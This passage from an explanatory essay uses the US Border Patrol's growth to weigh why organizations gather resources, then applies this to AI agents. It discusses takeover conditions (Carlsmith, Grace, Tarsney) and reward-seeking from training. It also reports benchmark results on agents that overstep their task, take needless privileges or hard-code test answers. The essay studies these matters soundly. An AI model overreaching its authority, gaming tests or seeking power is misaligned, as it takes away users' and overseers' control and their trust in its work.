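|---|---|---|---|
| The agency grew | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| The sponsor proposed the growth first | 15% | 15% | 60% |
| Officials later pressed for an expansion that offered them nothing | 50% | 10% | 10% |

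If we start with a one-third chance for each explanation, the first two observations put the sponsor explanation at 64 percent and the mission and private-ends explanations at 18 percent each. The third observation raises the mission explanation to 52 percent and lowers the sponsor explanation to 37 percent and the private-ends explanation to 10 percent. Multiplying like this is valid only if the observations are independent given each explanation. The exact percentages are not very reliable, but writing them down makes us ask how surprising each fact would be if our favorite explanation were wrong.

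### The US Border Patrol

The Border Patrol guards American borders between the official crossing points. It belongs to U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of the Department of Homeland Security. It had 4,028 agents in fiscal year 1993 and 21,444 in 2011, according to U.S. Border Patrol's *Border Patrol Agent Staffing by Fiscal Year*. Its budget rose from about $400 million in 1994 to $3.8 billion in 2017, according to U.S. Border Patrol's *Enacted Border Patrol Program Budget by Fiscal Year* (2019). Between those years, consumer prices rose by about 65 percent and the number of agents by about 350 percent, so spending per agent, adjusted for inflation, rose by about a quarter. An explanation of the budget's growth therefore has to account mainly for the increase in agents.

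Caseload doesn't explain the Border Patrol's growth in any simple way. Agents made more than 1.2 million apprehensions in 1993 and about 340,000 in 2011, when the force was five times as large. *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that CBP's encounters with people who had no permission to enter rose from around 680,000 in 2018 to more than 3 million in 2023. Yet the Border Patrol was missing its staffing targets by the end of that period. Apprehensions are also an awkward measure of demand, because a larger force may deter people from crossing and so reduce its own caseload.

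The Border Patrol had most influence over its growth at the beginning. In September 1993 Silvestre Reyes, who ran its El Paso sector, posted agents in a line along the border to prevent crossings instead of chasing people afterwards. The national strategy of 1994 used the same approach, which requires many agents. Congress soon wanted faster growth than the executive branch did. A 1996 law authorized at least 1,000 more agents a year for five years, but the force grew by only 369 in 1999, and President Clinton's budget for 2000 asked for no additional agents. Border Patrol officials may have wanted more than the president requested.

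President Bush started the next surge in May 2006 by setting a goal of increasing the force from 12,000 to 18,000. CBP reached that goal in December 2008, a few weeks early (Police Magazine, 2008).

From 2011 to 2016, the law required at least 21,370 agents, according to GAO's *Border Patrol* (2017). The agency counted 21,444, 21,394 and 21,391 in the first three of those years, at most 74 above the minimum. That looks like compliance, though the agency's budget also limited hiring. The legal minimum also prevents a useful test. Apprehensions were far below their 1990s level, so officials who cared only about the mission might have let the force shrink, but the law didn't allow them to.

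The force shrank anyway, because between 2013 and 2016 the agency hired an average of 523 agents a year and lost 904. By May 2017 it had about 19,500, roughly 1,900 fewer than authorized. Applicants had to pass a polygraph test, the postings were often remote, and other law enforcement agencies paid better. The Border Patrol met its targets from 2018 to 2020 and then missed them until at least early 2024. The target is the number of agents that appropriations will support, so meeting it is less impressive than it sounds.

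Unfilled posts don't show that officials were reluctant to grow. CBP spent about $41 million on marketing in 2023, around three times as much as in earlier years, and the Border Patrol paid for a partnership with a professional bull-riding association to find recruits. But this recruiting doesn't show that officials wanted a larger agency either, because they would also have tried to fill the posts if they were only following Congress's instructions. The vacancies are better evidence about the sponsor, Congress, which kept authorizing more agents than the agency could recruit.

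The clearest evidence comes from January 2017, when President Trump ordered the department to hire 5,000 more Border Patrol agents, according to DHS Office of Inspector General (2018). The Washington Times (2017) reported that the surge began as a campaign promise. The inspector general found that CBP couldn't supply complete data to show that it needed the agents, and CBP said it would be at least three years before it could describe its operational needs. If officials had sought 5,000 agents for the mission, they would probably have had an estimate ready. Congress never funded the increase, and by then it had dropped the staffing floor and asked for a staffing model that could justify the numbers.

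Democrats have also asked for more border agents. Kamala Harris promised more in her 2024 presidential campaign (Government Executive, 2024). In the press release *Sen. Ossoff Announces Funding to Hire New Border Agents*, Sen. Jon Ossoff's office celebrated a bipartisan law that paid for a force of 22,000.

### What the agency and its staff asked for

The Border Patrol also sought resources on its own initiative. All nine sectors on the southwest border told GAO that staffing limited what they could do. The Yuma sector already had 51 more agents than authorized, and it sought additional positions because illegal crossings there had increased. This is the kind of request the mission explanation predicts. A good follow-up would be to check whether Yuma offered to give the positions back when crossings fell.

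The agents' union, the National Border Patrol Council, has lobbied Congress more openly. *Why More Border Patrol Agents Quit*, from the American Federation of Government Employees, describes a hearing at which a union officer told a House panel that agents were leaving at nearly twice the rate in federal law enforcement as a whole. The union had also endorsed Trump during the 2016 primaries, so staff may have helped create some of the political demand.

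Staff can benefit more from shortages than from growth. If politicians insist on more agents than will apply, the agency has to pay more to attract recruits and keep its current staff. By 2024 it was offering recruits $20,000 to join, plus $10,000 for remote stations. An agent who cares only about pay therefore has reason to support a high staffing target, and gains most if the agency keeps missing it.

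The funding law of July 2025 combined political demand with private gain. Underwood (2025), in *DHS-Related Provisions in Public Law 119-21 (the “One Big Beautiful Bill Act”)*, breaks down the $64.7 billion that the law gave CBP:

- **Border wall:** $46.55 billion, or 72 percent of the total, went to barriers and related equipment. CBP planned only 65 staff positions from this money.
- **Hiring and training:** $4.1 billion covered several kinds of staff, including 3,000 more Border Patrol agents. That number appears in CBP's plan but not in the law.
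- **Bonuses:** CBP planned to spend $1.76 billion on Border Patrol recruitment, retention and performance bonuses through 2029, which is about $80,000 for each agent now serving.

Officials who wanted money to use freely wouldn't have chosen to receive most of it for a wall. The wall looks like a task from the sponsor, while the bonuses are what staff would want for themselves. But the bonuses also had political backing. A White House flyer, *Permanently Secures Our Borders* (2025), promoted both the 3,000 agents and a $10,000 annual bonus.

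Calls for more resources continued after the administration declared success. In May 2025 Mark Green, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, said the immediate crisis was under control but that agents needed more resources "to keep it that way", as Mitchell (2025) reported for The Daily Signal. Green's argument resembles the one about Bostrom's paperclip maker, which keeps checking its work after reaching its target, except that it came from a member of Congress, the agency's sponsor, rather than from the agency itself.

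CBP made a similar case a year later. The news site HSToday reported that the Border Patrol reached a record 21,471 agents in spring 2026 and that its chief spoke of "our progress toward 25,000 agents". This is public evidence that the agency's leaders want growth, but only weak evidence that they caused it, since the president who appoints CBP's leadership had been promising more agents for a decade.

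A further law in June 2026 gave CBP $26 billion that it can spend until 2029. Some of this only replaced ordinary funding, because that year's regular spending law left out border security programs (American Immigration Council, 2026), so adding the new money to a normal annual budget would exaggerate the growth. The law also protects the agency from yearly fights over its budget. National Border Patrol Council's *Secure America Act Signed* (2026) told members to expect "steady and consistent paychecks" without the threat of a shutdown. This gives the agency some autonomy, but the agency got it because Republicans in Congress wanted to end a nearly six-month funding dispute with Democrats, according to AP's *Trump signs bill giving nearly $70B to his immigration enforcement agenda* (2026).

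| Period | Number of agents | Who pressed for growth | Explanation with most support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–2005 | 4,028 to 11,264 | The agency's strategists, then Congress | Mission and sponsor |
| 2006–2009 | 12,349 to 20,119 | President Bush | Sponsor |
| 2011–2017 | 21,444 to about 19,500 | Congress, then President Trump | Sponsor |
| 2025–2026 | Record of 21,471 | The White House, House Republicans, CBP and the union | Sponsor, with help from officials and staff |

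Political demand therefore explains most of the growth. The mission explanation is best supported in the early 1990s, and private ends are more evident in pay than in the size of the force. Selection adds little, since we can follow one agency throughout and see who gave the orders. The record contains no clear case in which officials stood to gain nothing from a bigger force, so we can't tell how many of those who wanted one wanted it for the mission. The Border Patrol is a much weaker example of a narrow goal leading an organization to gather resources than its fivefold growth suggests.

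### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake is to infer an agency's intent from whether it grew or shrank. The Border Patrol shrank from 2013 to 2017 even though it was advertising for recruits and falling short of a legal minimum for staffing. Its growth in other years therefore doesn't by itself show that it was trying to grow.

Another mistake is to choose only famous cases. If we pick agencies because they grew, growth is certain under every explanation, so the ratio in the Bayesian calculation is exactly 1 and even the tiny shift from 50 to 53 percent disappears. The Border Patrol is a famous case. Its history can help us judge why it grew, but to learn how often agencies grow for the same reason, we would need a sample chosen some other way, such as every bureau in one department in 1990, including those that later closed.

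People also redefine an organization's mission after it grows so that the growth fits, as the March of Dimes did in its own history. After the September 11 attacks, the number of agents on the northern border rose from 340 in 2001 to 2,263 in 2010. If the mission was always to protect the country, those agents served the original goal. If it was to stop people from entering illegally between crossing points, much of the increase was for a new task, preventing terrorism. We should use documents from before the attacks to determine what the original mission was.

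Legal wording can also mislead us. The *Secure America Act*, a U.S. law of June 2026, provides $9.55 billion for Border Patrol agents and support staff to perform "functions other than immigration enforcement and customs functions". This wording more likely reflects how Senate committees divided the bill than a major change of mission for a force whose main work is catching people who cross the border illegally. The money came through the homeland security committee, while the judiciary committee handled the part of the bill that paid for immigration enforcement.

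## Deciding what carries over from organizations to AI agents

The Border Patrol grew mainly because politicians wanted a bigger one, with some help from its own officials and staff. An AI agent has no staff, and no legislature votes on its budget. Before we can learn anything about AI from a history like this, we have to work out what would correspond to each cause in an AI agent's case.

Rising demand is the easiest explanation for growth to apply to AI agents. An AI service needs more computing power when more people use it, and that need isn't evidence of what the system seeks. The four explanations for the remaining growth are harder to apply.

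| Cause of an organization's growth | Counterpart in an AI agent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Resources sought for the mission | The agent seeks resources for its assigned task | The agent's goals may not match the task |
| Officials' private ends | Unintended goals learned in training | Nobody knows in advance what these goals are |
| Tasks assigned by the sponsor | Users and developers give the agent more work and access | A user can grant access in seconds |
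| Selection among organizations | Training makes some behaviors more common | It happens inside one system, and much faster |

### Access that people hand over

Suppose a shop owner sets up an AI agent to answer customers' emails. She lets it look up orders in spring and issue refunds in summer, and by winter it spends $5,000 a month on advertising. The agent may never have requested any of this added power. As with the Border Patrol, we need to know who proposed each step. If the owner did, the growth isn't evidence that the agent seeks resources.

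Much of the growth in AI agents' powers will probably be of this kind. In an essay on when AI agents would seek power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that developers are already trying to build systems that can carry out a week-long coding project or run a company. An agent running a company would need control over its money.

Access matters even when people give it to an agent unprompted, because it changes what the agent could do later. An army that stages a coup doesn't have to seek weapons, because the government has already supplied them. An agent that has the password to the payment system is in a similar position.

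### Goals that nobody assigned

A single AI agent could have goals of its own that conflict with its task, even though it has no department heads seeking promotion. These goals could come from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes "fitness-seeking", a family of unintended motivations centered on doing well in training and evaluations. It reports that current AI systems routinely misbehave, for example by writing the expected test answers directly into their code, though their misbehavior is still somewhat incoherent.

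The closest human case is probably that of the executives who received bonuses for sales growth and bought other companies to reach their targets. Their boards wanted a more valuable firm but paid for sales growth, which was easier to measure.

The comparison with officials is weaker in two ways. We know roughly what people want from a job before they take it, but we have to discover what goals training has given a model. Also, the goal of getting high scores may not require many resources. A model with the goal of passing a coding test can cheat without money or extra computing power, so it would seek those only if they raised its score. Officials who want higher pay or more senior posts depend much more on somebody's budget.

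Merton's officials suggest another way that resource-seeking could develop. Their agency rewarded them for following rules until they valued the rules for their own sake. If a model's training tasks usually went better when it first obtained more access, it might similarly acquire a habit of obtaining access. We could test for this habit by giving the model tasks where access is useless. A model with the habit would still try to obtain access, while one that wanted access only as a means would not.

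### Selection during training

Selection played little part in the Border Patrol's history, but it may be the cause that carries over best to AI agents. Selection among agencies happens through closures, which can take decades to make a habit noticeably more common. Reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same task, adjusts the model, and repeats this many times in a single training run.

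Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the process with an equation that the geneticist George Price developed for evolution:

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs].

Here s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the answer's probability after one update to the model divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive when answers that show more of the trait tend to become more likely. The last term covers changes in the same answer's trait score during the update, and it is zero for any trait we can judge from the answer alone.

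Suppose 20 percent of a model's attempts begin with a request for extra access. An update makes each of these attempts 1.5 times as likely and every other attempt 0.875 times as likely. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.2, or 0.1, so the share rises from 20 to 30 percent. This can happen even if the grader ignored access, as long as the attempts that asked for it happened to score better. If no attempt ever asks for access, the covariance is zero and the update can't reinforce asking, just as selection among agencies can't spread a habit that none of them has.

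Soubki and colleagues tested this with a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint supposedly from another person, but training rewarded only correct answers. They varied how often the hints were right, then measured how much a wrong hint moved the model toward a wrong answer. When training hints had been right 10 or 25 percent of the time, wrong hints had almost no effect by the end of training. When they had been right 75 or 90 percent of the time, two of the three models in each group followed almost every wrong hint. One of the three models trained with hints that were right half the time did the same. A model trained without hints got 99 percent of the questions right, so the others could have learned the arithmetic too.

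The equation closely matched the changes, but only after they had happened. It can't forecast a whole training run, and following hints is very different from seeking resources.

Which habits should we expect training to favor? *Physics of RL*, a mathematical sketch posted on the forum LessWrong, compares two ways in which a model could learn to score well. It might learn skills that work in one training environment, which the sketch calls local skills, or it might learn to reason about what earns reward and act on that. *Physics of RL* writes the average reward in one environment as

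p × (reward when seeking reward) + (1 − p) × (reward otherwise),

where p is the share of attempts in which the model reasons about reward. If such reasoning scores better at first, training raises p. But training also improves the local skills, and if they catch up soon enough, the advantage disappears and p stops rising.

The variety of training environments can determine whether reward-seeking or local skills are reinforced more. If 1,000 rounds of practice all take place in one environment, a local skill benefits from all of them. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local skill gets only ten rounds, while a habit that carries over fully still benefits from all 1,000. In the sketch, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to overtake local skills. This depends on reward-seeking carrying over well and local skills carrying over badly. Other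 skills, such as arithmetic, are also useful in many environments without being reward-seeking. The sketch also makes assumptions that are acknowledged as unrealistic, such as sorting every attempt into one of two types.

Teun van der Weij and six coauthors developed a more general method, trait selection decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It measures how much each training pressure makes a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

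Evidence on whether real training produces reward-seekers is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of one model from different stages of its training and taught each that its grader wanted something different from what its users or developers wanted. Later versions sided more with the grader. The blogger vigji tried the same kind of experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and didn't find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026).

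A footnote in *Physics of RL* points out that the same reasoning could apply to seeking power as a means, if doing so is rewarded in enough of the training. This is close to instrumental convergence, except that power is useful across many environments rather than for many goals. Acquiring more resources can't increase reward if every training task comes with a fixed set of tools in a sealed environment, but it often will if the tasks involve running businesses or competing for computing time. A developer can therefore influence this cause of resource-seeking far more directly than a legislature can influence which habits survive among its agencies.

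### Grace's argument from corporations

If organizations resemble AI agents in some of these ways, we might expect the most capable organizations to have done what people fear from AI. Katja Grace uses this as an objection to the argument for AI catastrophe in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She sets out that argument in three steps: advanced AI systems will probably have goals, those goals will probably be very bad for people, and systems with such goals could take control of the future. She then replaces "AI system" with "corporation" throughout.

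Most of the argument still reads naturally when applied to corporations. Corporations pursue goals because that is profitable. Maximizing revenue isn't what people ultimately care about, and nobody knows how to give a company exactly the right goal. A large company can also do things that no individual could. Grace concludes that the argument proves too much, since it implies that corporations should be on their way to ruining the world, yet most people see them as a source of serious but manageable problems.

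She expects people to answer that corporations are made of humans who can rein them in, or that corporations aren't smart or coherent enough. She says any of these may be true, but then the argument about AI should include that reason, so that the argument applies to AI and not to corporations.

Grace acknowledges that the substitution leaves out a couple of pieces of the argument, but thinks they aren't essential. One is the claim that machine learning may produce goals nobody intended. Corporations aren't made by scoring millions of their attempts and reinforcing the best ones, so they differ from AI systems in where bad goals would come from.

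A more common answer is that AI systems could become more powerful than any corporation. A corporation employs a small fraction of humanity, its employees only partly share its aims, and coordinating them gets harder as it grows, so it has no obvious way to become stronger than everyone else put together. AI systems may not be limited in this way, and companies have reasons to keep making them more capable. On this view, the danger comes from continued improvement, so it matters little that a system slightly more capable than one person would be easy to contain.

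Rising ability is a difference of the kind Grace asked for, but it isn't enough by itself. A soldier with modern weapons could defeat many medieval soldiers but can't take over a country alone, because everyone else's weapons have improved too. An AI agent's chances depend on its lead over other people and other AI systems, and we can't infer the size of that lead from a general trend toward better AI.

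Grace may also have picked too mild an example. The most powerful human organizations are governments, some of which have built nuclear arsenals and brought disaster on millions of people. Governments also stop corporations from raising armies, so modern firms behave well partly because courts, tax collectors and police restrain them. The East India Company, which faced weaker restraint, began in 1600 as a group of English merchants and ended up ruling much of India with its own army, until the British government took over in 1858.

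Including governments makes the record more alarming but doesn't settle the question. No government has ever ruled everyone, and most have far too many goals to show what a narrow goal leads to. But governments do show that an organization's conduct depends heavily on whether anything stronger has power over it.

Grace's argument about the difficulty of taking over seems harder to answer. She would like a good romance, and taking over the universe might help if it took no effort. But it would be so difficult and require so many resources that it isn't worth considering for this or nearly any other human goal. She imagines AI systems that maximize Amazon's market share within broadly legal limits and never find that murdering everyone is the best strategy. The delivery firm stopped at ten warehouses for a similar reason. She also notes that someone who cares most about winning one timed game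 of chess shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to play better. Omohundro's robot has a reason to gather them only because it wants to win as many games as it can.

Adding the missing differences would give a longer argument, roughly that an AI agent will have reason to take power if it can do so easily, without many people's cooperation, and faster than others can respond. This version no longer applies to an ordinary corporation, but it needs evidence that an AI agent would be in such a position, which the history of corporations can't provide. Grace's objection therefore works against the short version of the argument but doesn't settle the longer one. She thinks the risk is a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could be nearly certain of disaster.

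### What power-seeking requires

Carlsmith provides a list of conditions that could fill in the longer argument. He is concerned with "rogue" behavior, in which an AI agent gains or keeps power in ways that people didn't intend, and he sorts its requirements into three groups:

- **Agency:** the agent makes plans, acts on them, sticks to them long enough to carry them out, and considers plans that involve going rogue.
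- **Motivation:** it cares about the results of its actions, over a long enough period to gain power and then use it.
- **Incentives:** going rogue is the best of its options, all things considered.

Carlsmith thinks AI companies are likely to build agents that meet the first two conditions, because useful assistants need most of the same abilities. He is much less certain about the third.

Most of the growth in agencies and firms happened within the rules. An agency that asks Congress for money and gets it has used the process Congress set up. Even Pinchot, who wanted control of the forests, got it by persuading legislators to pass a law. This history therefore provides much evidence about what officials do within the rules, but little about when they would break them.

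To explain the third condition, Carlsmith describes an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it, and if she did, she would have to live abroad under another name. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she likes her job, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

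We can turn this into a rough formula. Let p be the chance of success, A the value of succeeding, F the harm from failing, I her dislike of what she would have to do, and S the value of carrying on as normal. She steals if

p × A − (1 − p) × F − I > S.

Suppose A is 10, F is 6, I is 2 and S is 4. With a 50 percent chance of success, the left side is 5 − 3 − 2 = 0, which is less than S, so she stays honest. With the same goals, she would steal if her chance of success rose above 75 percent. If she minded lying and stealing much more, so that I was 7, she wouldn't steal even if success was certain.

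Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI catastrophe concentrates on an extreme version of this choice, in which an AI agent is so powerful that it could take over the world easily and in many different ways. Such an agent could ignore the harm from failing. Its dislike of particular methods would also matter less, because it could probably find one it didn't mind. Even a slight benefit from having power might be enough to motivate a takeover. For an agent with less of an advantage, every term in the formula matters, and we can no longer predict what it will do just from knowing that power would be useful to it.

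### When usefulness predicts pursuit

Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. He models an agent's future as a tree of choices and chance events, and compares options by the sets of results the agent could still bring about after choosing each one.

An AI agent might have to choose between a restricted role that leads only to result A and a broader role that lets it pick B or C. If we know nothing about its goals, each result is equally likely to be its favorite, so the broader role is the better choice two times out of three. If the broader role offered nine results, the figure would be 90 percent. If it offered those nine and A as well, it would never be the worse choice, whatever the agent's goals. But if one role offers A or B and the other offers C or D, the odds are even and we can't predict which role the agent will choose.

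This helps explain why Tarsney expects the thesis to predict more about agents that could gain nearly absolute power, since taking that power would give them almost everything the alternatives offer. Agencies rarely have such an option, because larger budgets usually come with conditions, so their history is mostly evidence about the situations where the thesis predicts least.

Other philosophers are more doubtful. Tarsney reports that Gallow argued in 2024 that some means are convergent but power isn't one of them. According to Tarsney, both Gallow and Thorstad mainly find the claim unsupported and don't try to prove it false.

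Tarsney derives his results by assuming that an agent always chooses the option with the highest expected value. He calls this a substantial assumption and doubts arguments that any highly optimized agent must behave this way. Organizations certainly don't, and Grace suggests that many AI systems won't either. She says they may push toward a result in familiar situations, as a thermostat does, without looking for new ways to achieve it. She adds that employers often prefer someone who predictably follows the rules to someone who advances the company's interests in unexpected ways, so AI customers may not want a perfect maximizer either. Knowing that power is useful would not help much in predicting what a system that isn't a maximizer will do.

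### The brakes on each

Organizations depend on people who can refuse. Suppose a fraud needs the cooperation of 100 employees, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of refusing and exposing it. The fraud would succeed only about 13 percent of the time. If the employees were replaced by 100 copies of one AI model that always made the same decision, there would be only a single 2 percent chance of refusal, and the fraud would succeed 98 percent of the time. But if the model were disposed to refuse, all 100 copies would refuse, and a dishonest manager couldn't find a more willing one among them.

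Real copies would fall somewhere between these cases. Carlsmith expects copies of a model to be very similar in trustworthiness, but each might seek power only for itself, and developers could monitor their communication. Models from different companies should be less alike, though similar training methods could give them similar faults.

Law restrains firms partly because the people who run them fear punishments such as prison, which can't be used on an AI agent. A developer can shut down or retrain an agent, but the threat deters it only if it has a goal that this would interfere with. On the other hand, AI agents may lack rights that corporations have, such as owning land and signing contracts in their own name. Grace imagines a future in which AI agents own no property, receive no pay and are widely distrusted, which keeps them from gaining much power however clever they are.

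Rivals constrain both organizations and AI agents. Carlsmith points out that by the time the first superintelligent AI agent appeared, slightly weaker systems would already be at work, some of them on the security of the company that built it. These systems would limit what the agent could do unless they joined it, so this constraint depends on AI systems not cooperating against people.

Cost also limits the growth of both organizations and AI agents, though less evenly. Copying a model is cheap, but running the copy takes chips and electricity. An agent that paid for these would eventually find that another copy cost more than it was worth, as the delivery firm did with warehouses. An agent that could break into other people's computers wouldn't have these expenses, and would stop only when the risk of discovery outweighed the gain.

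Speed may be the largest difference. The Border Patrol took 18 years to grow fivefold, which gave Congress plenty of time to reconsider. An AI agent that could copy itself might grow that much between two inspections. Speed also affects which goals give an agent reason to seek power. Carlsmith notes that an agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might not have time to hack into extra computers and use them. A faster agent might have time, so the short deadlines that make many tasks safe today could offer less protection.

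### Organizations run by AI

People could also lose their ability to restrain agencies and firms without any AI agent going rogue. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments have served people partly because they needed them in roles such as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, that need weakens, and people could slowly lose influence over institutions they still officially control.

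The Border Patrol could not fill all the posts that politicians approved. If AI systems could have done the work, each increase could have taken effect at once. People can also leave when an organization changes its mission, as some March of Dimes volunteers did, or close it when the work is done, as Freedom to Marry's leaders did. AI agents assigned to a single cause might have no other work to move on to.

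Competition between firms could push in the same direction. If firms with human staff sometimes lose business because an employee refuses to do something profitable, firms staffed by AI may take their place, even if no owner set out to remove employees who object.

People might keep some control over AI-run companies by controlling what those companies need, such as chips, electricity and bank accounts. Pfeffer and Salancik's theory suggests that such a company would try to free itself from this dependence, perhaps by buying a power plant, as a carmaker might buy its only supplier of brakes. People would keep their control only while the law could block such purchases and suppliers were willing to refuse a customer that a competitor would accept.

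## Checking what AI agents have done with resources and scope

If AI agents tend to gather resources, we should see some sign of it in what they have done so far. Researchers have logged well over 100,000 test runs in which an agent could do more than it was asked, and AI companies have described several incidents in which agents took computing power or entered other people's systems. Most of this evidence is about behavior that only resembles resource-seeking.

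Suppose a shop owner asks her AI agent when Mrs. Lee's order will arrive. If the agent finds the date and then emails Mrs. Lee about it, it has gone beyond its task, which is called scope overreach. If it finds the date by logging in as an administrator when the ordinary staff login would have been enough, it has stayed within its task but used more access than it needed. If it then keeps the administrator password, or moves $200 into an account it controls, in case they are useful later, it is accumulating resources.

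Instrumental convergence most directly predicts that agents will accumulate resources. Emailing Mrs. Lee gives the agent no new power, and an administrator login that it uses once and closes does not help it with its next goal.

Each behavior could have any of three causes. The agent may have misread its scope and believed the owner wanted the email. It may have been zealous about the task, crossing a limit to make success quicker or more likely. Or it may have been seeking means, taking something because it would help with many goals besides this task. Zeal and means-seeking overlap, since an agent that takes money to finish its task is using money as a means. But once the task no longer needs the money, only means-seeking would give the agent a reason to take more. As with the rival explanations for an agency's growth, the useful evidence comes from situations where the explanations predict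 different behavior.

| Cause | If someone spells out the limits | If the allowed route fails | Once the task needs nothing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread scope | Overreach mostly stops | Little change | Continues only if the agent misjudges where the task ends |
| Task zeal | Overreach falls, but may return under pressure | Overreach rises | The agent stops |
| Means-seeking | The agent holds back only if it expects someone to catch it | Little change | The agent keeps taking |

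### Going beyond the task

The broadest test of scope is AuthorizationBench, from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). It has 286 tasks developed from 44 real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. For each task, the researchers wrote down what the user asked for, what counted as finishing, and which actions fell outside the assignment. In one task, the user wants help with a programming error and suggests consulting a forum, and the agent oversteps if it posts there under the user's name. An agent could finish every task without overstepping, but the software did not prevent it from overstepping.

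Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, inside three agent frameworks, which are the software that gives a model tools and passes back the results. Agents overreached in 19.2 percent of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 percent for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in the same framework. Agents completed 92 percent of the tasks and overreached about as often in completed runs as in all runs, so competence did not prevent overreach.

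Extra reasoning made almost no difference to the overall rate, which was 19.3 percent at low effort and 19.1 percent at high effort. But GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0 to 13.9 percent, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2 to 19.6 percent. More thought should have lowered the rate if agents overreached mainly because they read instructions carelessly, and might have raised it if they overreached because they had worked out that more power would be useful. Neither pattern held across all four models.

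The tasks put 14 kinds of pressure on the agents, which Zhang and colleagues call situational triggers. Five come from the user's instructions, such as a vague request or an old order that no longer applies. The other nine come from the surroundings, such as an urgent problem next to the task or an approved procedure that takes more steps than a shortcut. Two of those nine are malicious, including a forged approval. In 87 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the pressure was malicious, agents overreached in 23.5 percent of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6 percent under malicious pressure. Zhang and colleagues did not rank the 14 triggers, so we can't tell whether vague wording, which suggests misread scope, led to more overreach than an inconvenient procedure, which suggests zeal.

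Agents asked the user something before finishing in 32 percent of runs, and they overreached less often in those runs (14.0 percent) than in the rest (21.6 percent). But in 214 of the 313 overreaching runs that included a question, the agent asked only after it had first overstepped. By the study's counts, agents asked before any overreach in 2,034 runs and went on to overreach in 99 of them, or about 5 percent. That figure overstates the benefit of asking, because an agent that oversteps in its first minute has no chance to ask beforehand. The simulated user also refused every out-of-scope action that an agent proposed, whereas a busy person might agree.

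AuthorizationBench provides little evidence of means-seeking, because many of the actions outside the assignment, such as posting on a forum, would not have given the agent anything it could keep.

Telling coding agents what the user has agreed to can greatly reduce how often they overreach. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless chores, such as tidying a folder that contained both junk and the only copy of some passwords. They wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, which were identical except that one included a paragraph setting out what the user had agreed to. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, running a model called GLM-4.6, overreached in none of the scenarios with the paragraph and in 13 (17.1 percent) without it. When it ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, it overreached in 3.9 percent of scenarios with the paragraph and 15.8 percent without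 it.

This suggests that the agent misread its scope, since the files would have been just as useful to a means-seeking agent in both versions. The size of the effect is much less certain. It shrank from 17.1 to 2.6 percentage points in a larger set of scenarios that also varied the wording, the files and the distractions. With another model, two repetitions of the version without the paragraph gave rates of 6.6 and 21.1 percent.

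The framework affected overreach more than the model did. Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7 percent of runs inside Claude Code but in 1.1 percent inside OpenHands, which pauses for permission before continuing. But a permission check would restrain an agent whatever its motive, so the gap is better evidence about how to prevent overreach than about why it happens.

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 10,000 runs, attributed 56 percent of the variation in overreach to the framework and 21 percent to the model, with the rest depending on the combination. The highest rate, 57.2 percent, came from OpenHands running the model GLM-5, although OpenHands had been the most cautious framework in the earlier study. The follow-up steered runs toward the scenarios that had already caused the most trouble and added small nudges, so its overall rate of 19.5 percent isn't an estimate of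 how often agents overreach in ordinary use.

Misreading can't be the whole explanation. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) showed ten models a proposed action and asked whether an agent should go ahead or check with the user, then gave them the same situations as tasks to carry out with tools. All ten checked with the user less often when acting than when judging, and for one model the rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 percent. They seem to have recognized limits that they then ignored when they had a task to finish, which is consistent with zeal. But the tasks didn't show them the proposed action, so some models may never have considered whether it needed permission.

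Three of the models also took a separate test with written rules that settled every case, and they followed them 97.3 to 100 percent of the time. People find the unwritten limits hard too. Pochampally's three human annotators all agreed on only 79 of the 156 scenarios. In 12 of the scenarios, the user had asked for something narrower than the proposed action, but in eight of those 12, most of the annotators would still have let the agent go ahead.

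### Choosing more access than the task needs

Studies of access come closer to the question of resources, because a stronger tool gives an agent more power. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built 544 scenarios, each with six tools that could do the job. Three of the tools carried privileges that the job didn't require. The other three sometimes failed for a temporary reason, such as a lost connection. They counted an agent as choosing too much access if it used one of the more powerful tools while it still had a weaker one left to try.

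Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30 percent of scenarios, and one small model, Qwen3-8B, did it in 65 percent. Three models, including GPT-5.2, stayed below 10 percent. GPT-5.2 began with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one after trying a single weaker tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. Several other models showed the same pattern. This is what we would expect from zeal, since an agent seeking power for later use would have reason to take the strong tool at once.

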